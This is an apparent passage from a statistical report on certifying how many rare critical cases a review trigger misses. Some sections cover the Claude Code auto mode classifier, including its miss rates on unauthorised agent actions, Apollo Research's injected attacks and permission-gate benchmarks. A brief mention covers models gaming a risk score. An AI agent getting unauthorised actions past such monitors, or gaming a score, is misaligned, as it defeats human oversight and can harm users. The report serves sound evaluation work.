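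If the sample does include one of the two low-scoring misses, that case counts as 18 misses and the estimate rises from 8 to 26. The average over all possible samples is the correct number, 10, but most estimates are too low and a few are far too high. With only 200 labels in the low band, each would represent 450 cases, and a single miss would raise the estimate from 8 to 458.

Pinterest uses importance sampling to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules, and it watches for such weights. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) recommend sampling risky content more heavily only while the effective sample size (which falls as the weights become more unequal) stays above a set minimum. They also flag estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted violations. Both checks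 are useful, but neither can reveal a violation that received a low risk score and wasn't sampled.

### What a good score saves in the running example

A score can help with certification if the organisation also samples enough of the low-scoring cases. Certification at 90% recall allows 21 misses, so if the organisation labels the whole top band and finds eight, it must rule out 14 or more in the other 90,000 cases. At 95% confidence, this takes

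$$90{,}000\times\left(1-0.05^{1/14}\right)\approx 17{,}300$$

further labels with no critical case among them. The two remaining misses both stay out of that sample 65% of the time. The table compares this with random samples from the whole pool.

| Audit for 90% recall | Misses allowed in the random sample | Total labels | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 3 | 30,000 | 61% |
| Whole pool | 4 | 35,100 | 71% |
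| Whole pool | 6 | 44,500 | 87% |
| Top band, then a sample of the rest | 0 | 22,300 | 65% |
| Top band, then a sample of the rest | 1 | 31,700 | 91% |

At a pass rate of about 65%, using the score reduces the number of labels needed by a quarter to a third. Most of the remaining labels are in the low band. The lower bound that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved implies that any valid audit needs at least 5,800 labels there on average.

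The certificate is valid even if the score is poor, because people label the entire top band, which gives its exact number of misses, and a random sample of the rest. If the score were useless and all ten misses were in the low band, the organisation would need 16,500 labels for a 26% chance of passing, compared with 12,100 for the same chance without the score.

*SemReuse* (2026), which certifies the reuse of stored answers in database searches, extends this idea to several bands. If the sample from the discarded records can't certify the target recall, the method works through them in score bands until it meets the target or runs out of bands. It fixes the order of the bands, normally highest score first, before sampling. An organisation that copies this must also divide its 5% risk among the attempts.

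If eight of the ten misses are in the next 5,000 cases, the organisation should consider lowering the threshold to review those cases every year. That would double the review share to 10% and raise recall from 95% to 99%. Certification would also take fewer labels. With 198 critical cases caught, certifying 90% recall takes about 11,000 clean labels from the remaining pool, and the new trigger would pass 77% of the time.

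### Labels made by a machine

A language model can label far more cases than people can. Dobi and colleagues report that it cut Pinterest's labelling costs by a factor of more than ten. But its false alarms, like those of human labellers, can far outnumber the real critical cases. If the model recognises a fraction *r* of critical cases and wrongly marks a fraction *f* of harmless ones as critical, the measured rate is

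$$\theta_L = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

where θ is the true rate. In the running example, a model with *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.1% would report 104 critical cases in the unflagged pool, when there are only ten. Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L-f}{r-f}$$

This gives the correct answer of ten only if the organisation knows *f* almost exactly. An estimate of 0.09% gives 21, and an estimate of 0.11% gives a negative number. Estimating *f* with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 human labels on harmless cases, more than the whole pool contains.

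Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to know *r* and *f*. People label a small random sample of *L* cases, and the machine labels these and *U* others. With $z_i$ for the human label and $g_i$ for the machine's, the estimate, as given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{machine only}} g_i + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{both}}\left(z_i-\lambda g_i\right)$$

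The first part is the machine's answer, scaled by λ, and the second corrects it using the cases that people also labelled. The machine's bias is added in the first part and subtracted in the second, so it cancels on average for any λ fixed in advance.

With the best λ and many machine-labelled cases, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between human and machine labels. For rare events, this is roughly the machine's recall times its precision. Here the recall is about 0.9, but only nine of the 104 misses the machine flags are real, so the variance falls by about 0.9 × 9/104, or 8%. The best λ is about 0.09. With λ = 1, the variance would be nearly ten times what the human labels give alone, because the false alarms add more noise than the real detections remove.

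Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine this correction with active testing by applying the weights $v_t$ to the corrected labels:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}v_t\left(z_t-\lambda(g_t-\bar{g})\right)$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the machine's average over the whole pool. The method generally gave more accurate estimates than random sampling or ordinary active testing. In the image tests, ordinary active testing did worse than random sampling, probably because its surrogate predicted errors poorly. These experiments measured average prediction loss, not the frequency of a rare event. The method's confidence intervals are guaranteed only in the limit of many labels.

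Recall is a ratio, so it needs a different formula. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, start from the recall $\hat{\theta}_n$ measured on the human-labelled sample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{\theta}_n + \omega\left(\hat{\theta}^{\,g}_{\text{all}} - \hat{\theta}^{\,g}_n\right)$$

The terms in brackets are recall measured against machine labels, first on all cases and then on the human-labelled sample only. The factor ω plays the same role as λ. This guarantee also applies only to large samples, and 1,000 random decisions from the running example would include just two critical cases on average.

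Small samples can make confidence intervals unreliable even when events aren't rare. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated a simple version of the method with human labels for a tenth of the cases. The 95% intervals contained the true value only about 87% of the time. Fitting the prediction model on separate parts of the data raised this to about 94%.

A better use of the machine labels in the running example is to have people check the 104 apparent misses. That would find nine of the ten real misses with very little work. To certify 90% recall, the organisation would still have to show that there are fewer than 13 misses among the 94,896 cases the machine labelled harmless. This takes about 19,500 human labels that reveal no misses, and the trigger would pass 79% of the time.

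### When the second model has the same blind spots

So far the second model has recognised 90% of the cases that the trigger missed. It may do much worse if it resembles the trigger. Suppose it also catches 95% of all critical cases. If its misses were unrelated to the trigger's, it would find 9.5 of the ten on average. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that it misses a case that the trigger missed is

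$$0.05 + 0.95\rho$$

With ρ = 0.68, this is about 70%, and the second model would find only three of the ten.

That value of ρ comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which measured how often copies of the same language model made the same mistakes on 50 forecasting questions. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation could be higher or lower for review triggers, but asking the same model several times is a weak check.

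Using another company's model may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the shared blind spots, because the study defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. By that definition, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such estimates depend heavily on how much agreement one expects from independent models and on which questions one includes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

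A model that checks itself has an even more basic problem, which is that it "can never disagree" with the model under test, as Kossen and colleagues put it, and has to rely on that model's own uncertainty. When they used an image classifier's uncertainty to choose its test cases, the estimates were worse than with random sampling. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, a different type of model that makes different mistakes. An organisation should likewise use design data to choose its second model by how well it finds the trigger's known misses, not just by its overall accuracy.

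It should also reserve some labels for a uniform sample, in which every unflagged case has the same chance of selection. One way is to mix the two kinds of sampling:

$$q_i' = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{N_0}$$

With ε = 20%, every case has at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so no weight in the importance-sampling formula can exceed five. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) adjusts the mixture to the quality of the score so that the estimate is never worse than one from uniform sampling.

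The organisation can also draw the uniform sample separately and use it to compute an exact bound that doesn't depend on the score. If it reserves 2,000 of its 10,000 labels for this, and the trigger has missed 190 critical cases instead of ten, the uniform sample has a 98% chance of including at least one of them, even if the second model scores them all as harmless. If the trigger has missed only ten, the sample will probably include none. The organisation could then certify that the trigger missed at most 140 critical cases, which means a recall of at least 57%.

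## Can constructed cases, extrapolation or prior evidence replace tail data?

Better sampling reduces the number of labels an organisation needs, but it can't produce critical cases that never happened. When only thirty critical cases are on record, people construct test cases, extrapolate from milder incidents to severe ones, or rely on what they know about how the system works. Each approach replaces the missing data with an assumption, and a few real cases are sometimes enough to show that the assumption is false.

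### Constructed cases

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its "auto mode", a classifier checks risky actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user didn't authorise. These are the critical cases here, and a miss is one that the classifier lets through.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the auto mode classifier missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions from employees' sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

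Anthropic published these rates without the counts. If 17% means nine of 52, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The count may not be exactly nine, because the classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the same actions, which would be 3.4 of them, so the rates may be averages over several runs. For the synthetic set, 57 misses in 1,000 give a much narrower interval of 4.3% to 7.3%, but the synthetic rate is wrong for the real actions. If the classifier missed real actions at a rate of 5.7%, the probability of nine or more misses among 52 would be only 0.3%.

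The two sets also contain different kinds of action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Whether the user agreed is probably in question less often with a synthetic data leak.

Even the 17% may be too low. An employee refused each of the 52 actions or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these 52 actions, so they are not a fully independent test.

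In a third test, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the classifier improved, but Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

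An outside test found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the limits of the user's permission are not. The miss rate was 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), and 70.3% among the actions that the classifier evaluated. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and see no contradiction.

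Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test on newer versions of Claude Code and two competing products. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), then 10 and 16 when the researchers submitted the same actions twice more. When they added a statement to each request saying what the user permitted, the misses fell from 16 to 2, with the actions and their labels unchanged.

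Much of this result comes from how the benchmark labelled actions. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's tools, so the benchmark counted misses on rules that nobody had told the classifier about. That choice is defensible, since a cautious assistant would ask first.

| Test of the Claude Code classifier | Miss rate |
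|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after hardening | 7% |
| AmPermBench, newer version, permissions stated (24 actions) | 8% |
| 52 real actions that someone had noticed | 17% |
| AmPermBench, newer version (24 actions) | 54% |
| AmPermBench, original test | 81% |

Changes to the classifier account for some of these differences, but most of them come from the cases. If a fraction $w_j$ of critical cases is of type *j*, and the system misses a fraction $m_j$ of that type, the overall miss rate is

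$$m = \sum_j w_j m_j$$

Suppose a classifier misses 5.7% of clear-cut cases and 81% of ambiguous ones. Its overall miss rate is 17% if 15% of the cases are ambiguous, and 43% if half of them are. People who construct test cases also choose the mix, so they can honestly report almost any figure in between.

Constructed cases can estimate the miss rate for each type if they resemble real cases of that type, but they can't show how common each type is. An organisation can still put an upper limit on the overall miss rate, because it can't be higher than the rate for the worst type. If the organisation tests each type separately and every type passes at a 5% limit, the overall rate is below 5% whatever the mix. This requires a complete list of types and, for each type, 59 cases that vary as much as real ones, rather than 59 versions of the same fraud.

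A miss on a constructed case is useful without any of these assumptions, since it reveals a weakness the team can fix. A clean result is harder to interpret. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's classifier a stronger model, its misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but the stronger model had refused to answer at the second stage, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

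A single real critical case that fits none of the constructed types shows that the list of types is incomplete. Real cases can also show that the miss rate measured on constructed cases is too low. For example, nine misses in 52 real cases are too many for a rate of 5.7%, even though 52 cases are too few to certify a low miss rate.

Sometimes no such cases occur. The three coding agents in Yang and colleagues' study attempted no unauthorised actions in 384 further runs where the permissions were stated, so those runs provided no cases on which to measure the classifiers.

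### Extrapolating from milder cases

An organisation that has never lost $10 million on one decision may have lost $100,000 many times. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to decide how high to build a dyke, studies how to estimate the frequency of very large values from moderately large ones. Its central result is that above a high enough threshold *u*, the excesses of many different kinds of data follow roughly the same formula, the generalised Pareto distribution:

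$$P(X > u+y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, and the chance of a larger value falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, the chance falls more slowly, and the tail is called heavy. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible value.

The answer depends enormously on ξ. Suppose an organisation sets the threshold at $100,000 and σ is $50,000:

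| Tail index ξ | Chance that a loss above $100,000 also exceeds $600,000 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | none |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 243 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 36 |

For large samples, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$, where *n* is the number of cases above the threshold. With 100 such cases and an estimate of zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. Losses of $600,000 or more could then be impossible, or they could make up one in 243 of the losses above $100,000.

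Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how estimating tail shape from too few cases can mislead researchers. Zhou scored the toxicity of language models' answers to test whether the shape of the tail gave information that averages did not. In a pilot with 100 tail cases per setting, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise the tail-shape parameter ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts instead of 2,000, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 with 80% probability requires at least 1,570 tail cases per model.

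The high values of ξ were an error. The toxicity scores were probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and many of the worst answers scored just below that limit. On a scale without a limit, the estimates of ξ for all four models were between −0.18 and zero. An organisation that extrapolates a risk score between 0 and 100 could make the same mistake.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extreme value theory to a problem much like that of a rare miss. A language model may answer a thousand test queries safely and still give a dangerous answer to one of the next hundred thousand. Counting dangerous answers in the test gives zero. But each query has its own probability *p* of producing one, and researchers can measure or approximate this probability even when it is tiny. The method works as follows:

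1. Convert each query's probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, note the fraction *S* of queries that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, through these ten points. The slope *a* is negative.
4. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$ to forecast the highest score among *n* queries, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert this back into a probability.

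For example, suppose one test query in 100 has a probability $p$ above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. On the line through these two points, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by two thirds. The forecast probability for the worst query is then about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by factors of thousands. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted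 a bell curve to all the scores.

These results are impressive for ten data points, but the test and deployment queries came from the same source, and no deployment was more than a thousand times the size of the test. Real systems may receive billions of queries, from people who change their approach when a query fails.

Later tests have given mixed results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured *p* itself, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly used the probability of one fixed answer. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. Using 30% of 7,725 queries, they accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%.

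That test was easy because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first. All the queries were also rewordings of 309 originals, so a random split probably put versions of the same question in both groups. The rewordings also show how easily a test can miss a dangerous query. For one question to the model Phi-4, the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

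Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the Jones method on real user prompts labeled toxic. They forecast the highest probability, across a set of prompts, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

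Schwarzer and Niekum state that the method assumes the tail continues in a straight line as far as the forecast goes, and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst results in deployment. The second assumption fails easily. If a new type of fraud accounts for one case in 10,000, a test on 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of including none, while 100,000 cases will include about ten. If the test includes none, the line describes only the older types of fraud, and fitting it better would not help.

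Their own solution is to train the model until its worst results follow the line, instead of changing the forecast. On new sets of the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error to about a third. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

To estimate a review trigger's missed critical cases by extrapolation, an organisation needs a measure other than the trigger's own risk score, such as the money lost on automated decisions. The trigger scored the missed cases as safe, so the high end of its score contains no information about them.

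It can then test the method on its own records by using losses from earlier years to forecast the largest loss in the latest year. Splitting the records by date is a harder test than splitting them at random, because new types of loss then appear only in the later records. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) uses extreme value theory to set alarm thresholds for monitoring systems, and calls the fitted threshold an operating point rather than a guarantee. It treats the calibration as disproved if tail errors fall outside the stated uncertainty or vary unstably as the threshold changes.

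Such checks can only test the range of losses in the records. An organisation needs about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss beyond the one-in-100,000 level.

### What testing alone can't show

Engineers who build aircraft controls or nuclear protection systems have long wanted to claim failure rates far lower than they can test. Two 1993 papers, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why testing alone can't show that a system meets a target such as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

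Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who starts without a strong view and sees a system run for *t* hours without failing should give it only about even odds of running another *t* hours without a failure. Similarly, after 30 critical cases without a failure, the odds that the next 30 will also be free of failures are about even.

Butler and Finelli considered a common way around the problem, combining several separately written programs. Two triggers that each miss 5% of critical cases would together miss only 0.25% if their misses were independent. But that independence is an assumption, and checking the 0.25% figure directly would take about 1,200 critical cases.

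Driverless cars made the argument famous. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

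without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

The miles have since accumulated faster than that. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) put the total for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, at more than 20 million in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths over that distance. Cars no safer than human drivers would have a 25% chance of covering it without a death, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence that the cars are safer.

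Less severe crashes provide much more data because they are more common. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, but extending it to deaths requires assuming that deaths fall along with injuries. A driverless car might avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills, which only data on deaths could reveal.

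### Starting from what is already known

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian inference, they express this knowledge as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one.

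Zhao and colleagues explain that conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than $10^{-3}$". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

For a review trigger, let $c_0$ be the prior confidence that the miss rate is at most some goal *g*. The organisation wants to show that the rate is at most *p*, a looser limit. If all *n* critical cases in the test are clean, the worst prior puts the whole of $c_0$ at exactly *g* and the rest just above *p*, where a clean sample is least able to rule it out. The confidence that the limit holds is then

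$$c = \frac{c_0(1-g)^n}{c_0(1-g)^n+(1-c_0)(1-p)^n}$$

Solving for *n* shows how much testing the prior replaces. With a goal of 1%, a limit of 5% and a target confidence of 95%, the numbers are:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% | Clean critical cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72 |
| 70% | 51 |
| 80% | 38 |
| 90% | 19 |
| 95% | 0 |

The ordinary zero-failure test needs 59 failure-free cases. An organisation that is already 90% confident needs about a third as many, and one that is already 95% confident needs none, because its conclusion is just its prior. For driverless cars, 90% prior confidence that they are a hundred times safer than human drivers would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to about 69 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could make the testing feasible. Zhao and colleagues agree for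 certain ranges of targets and prior beliefs, but say that some targets will still be too high to verify in practice.

A single failure can completely change the result. Suppose an organisation is 90% confident that a trigger's miss rate is at most 1%, and tests it on 50 critical cases. If the trigger misses none, the organisation's confidence that the miss rate is below 5% rises to about 99%. If it misses one, a prior concentrated at a miss rate of 1% still gives 93%. But the organisation's belief also allows a rate of 0.01%. A trigger that good would almost never miss one case in 50, so the miss is strong evidence against it, and a prior concentrated at that rate gives only 18%. Assuming the worst rate that the belief allows is therefore cautious after a clean record but much too optimistic after a miss. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that naive attempts to be conservative can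 have this effect.

Poor records can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors use them cautiously, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They studied software that decides whether a driverless car should intervene to avoid danger. Some logs record the software's errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. In the paper's example, the software makes two errors of each kind in 50,000 decisions. The overall error rate is 0.008%, but if only 20 of those decisions had called for intervention, the miss rate would be 10%.

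These calculations also assume independent cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops this assumption for successive miles of driving and finds that failures can allow confidence in a limit to grow towards certainty. This is because a few isolated failures among many successes provide some evidence, which a clean record can't, that failures don't cluster.

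### Where the prior confidence comes from

The conclusion then depends on why the organisation is 90% confident. Zhao and colleagues say the figure should come mainly from experience of how many similar systems proved sound after passing similar checks. That works best for simple components, such as a fixed limit on transfers. A team can't inspect and exhaustively test a learned risk score in the same way, and Zhao and colleagues say nobody can yet prove that the learned parts of a driverless car are designed correctly. They suggest basing prior confidence on simpler safety systems around those parts, such as one that stops the car.

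The organisation could look at its own earlier triggers instead. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of its triggers meet the 1% goal, it would need 29 earlier triggers that all met it, each with its own reliable audit. Few organisations have built that many, so the 90% will usually be someone's judgement, and it shouldn't come from the people who built the trigger.

Critical cases can expose an overconfident prior. If the miss rate is 1% or less, the probability of two or more misses among 19 cases is at most 1.5%, so two misses should make the organisation abandon the claim. But a bad trigger may not produce two misses. Even one with a true miss rate of 10% has a 14% chance of getting through 19 cases without a miss. An organisation that tests fewer cases because it is confident in its prior is also less likely to discover that this confidence was misplaced.

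## Does a case sent to a human get caught?

A trigger only delivers cases to people, who still have to notice what is wrong with them. The share of critical cases that the whole process catches is

$$\text{share caught} = \text{trigger's recall} \times \text{reviewers' detection rate}$$

where the detection rate is the fraction of flagged critical cases that reviewers stop. With a recall of 95% and a detection rate of 80%, the process catches 76%. In the running example, the trigger flags 190 of the 200 critical cases, reviewers stop 152 of them, and 48 get through.

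The trigger missed only ten of those 48. Raising its recall from 95% to 99% would lift the share caught to 79%, while raising the reviewers' detection rate from 80% to 90% would lift it to 85.5%. An organisation that pays for 12,100 audit labels to certify its trigger but never tests its reviewers may be measuring the smaller source of missed cases.

### People miss what they rarely see

The best-known evidence comes from Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), whose volunteers searched images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

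Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with students who looked for a tool among other objects. As prevalence fell from 50% to 10% to 2%, the share of tools the students missed rose from 10% to 19% to 31%. A second group, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Many had evidently seen the tool but had already hit "absent" out of habit. This suggests a simple safeguard, a short delay in which a reviewer can take back an approval, but it may not help with harder material. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that in difficult searches people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even when they could correct or had to confirm their answers.

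*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. In the standard model of such decisions, an increase in misses from 7% to 30% means the evidence threshold has risen by about one standard deviation. A reviewer who used to stop 3% of harmless cases would then stop only about 0.2%. Lowering the threshold again would recover the misses but cause more false alarms.

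The real effect may be smaller than these experiments suggest. It was larger in studies that told people after every image whether they were right, which few workplaces do. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies reported more extreme effects, a common sign of publication bias. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rare lesions were no more likely to be missed than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention, which would make breaks a better remedy than a lower threshold.

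But the effect has also appeared in a working clinic. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read the same images in a laboratory session where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence, but one would expect radiologists to try harder in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

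People also tend to miss particular kinds of target that rarely appear. In a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the running example, 3.8% of reviewed cases are critical, but if one type of fraud accounts for five of those 190 critical cases, it makes up only 0.1% of what reviewers see.

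### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Most of this research concerns images. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test closer to the review of software decisions, comparing people with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. As they worked, the program asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

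The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that decline could reflect which testers reach 50 prompts, since those who click quickly get there sooner.

These figures probably understate what a careful reviewer can do. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or customers of their own to protect. They also had a coding task to finish, whereas a fraud investigator's whole job is to look for fraud. Anthropic, which makes the classifier, published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the results are a group average and can't show whether a few people would catch nearly everything.

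Still, real users don't look much more attentive. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval. Plans probably give people more to disagree with, but the difference suggests that people think more carefully about a few substantial decisions than about many small ones.

### When both layers miss the same case

Because people and classifier judged the same commands, the study also shows how far their mistakes overlap. Anthropic gives enough counts to fill in the whole table:

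| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes, people would have blocked about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They blocked six (about 5%). If the commands were independent, chance alone would produce six or fewer blocks less than 1% of the time. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a handful, the evidence is weaker. The most likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to both people and the classifier.

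Multiplying the miss rates for people (86.4%) and the classifier (11.0%) predicts that 9.5% of dangerous commands would get past both, but the actual figure was 10.4%. The gap is small here only because people caught so few of the commands. Adding a person behind the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Overlapping misses do more harm when both layers are good, as with two reviewers who read the same case. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, showed people the same images twice to see whether they missed the same targets again. On a scale from 0 (misses are purely random) to 1 (the same targets always get missed), the overlap averaged about 0.2 for targets that stood apart and 0.3 for clustered targets. If this overlap works like the correlation between a trigger and a second model,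 two reviewers who each miss 20% of critical cases would both miss 7.2% or 8.8% of them, compared with 4% if their misses were unrelated. The experiment tested one person looking twice, and two people may overlap more or less. Chen and Howe cite an earlier study in which a second searcher hardly helped, because the two tended to miss the same targets.

In a review process, the trigger and the reviewer work in sequence and both have to succeed, so overlap in what they miss has the opposite effect and raises the share of critical cases caught. If the trigger misses the cases that people would also miss, the flagged cases are easier, and reviewers do better on them than on critical cases in general. In Anthropic's data, people blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, compared with 13.6% of all commands. With or without overlap, the formula at the start of this section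 is exact only if the detection rate is measured on critical cases that the trigger flagged.

### A wider trigger can catch fewer cases

Lowering the trigger's threshold raises its recall but also sends reviewers more harmless cases. In the earlier example, doubling the review share to 10% raises recall from 95% to 99%. Reviewers would then see 198 critical cases among 10,000, so the critical share would fall from 3.8% to 2.0%. If their detection rate dropped from 80% to below 76.8%, they would catch fewer critical cases than before, even though they reviewed twice as many cases overall.

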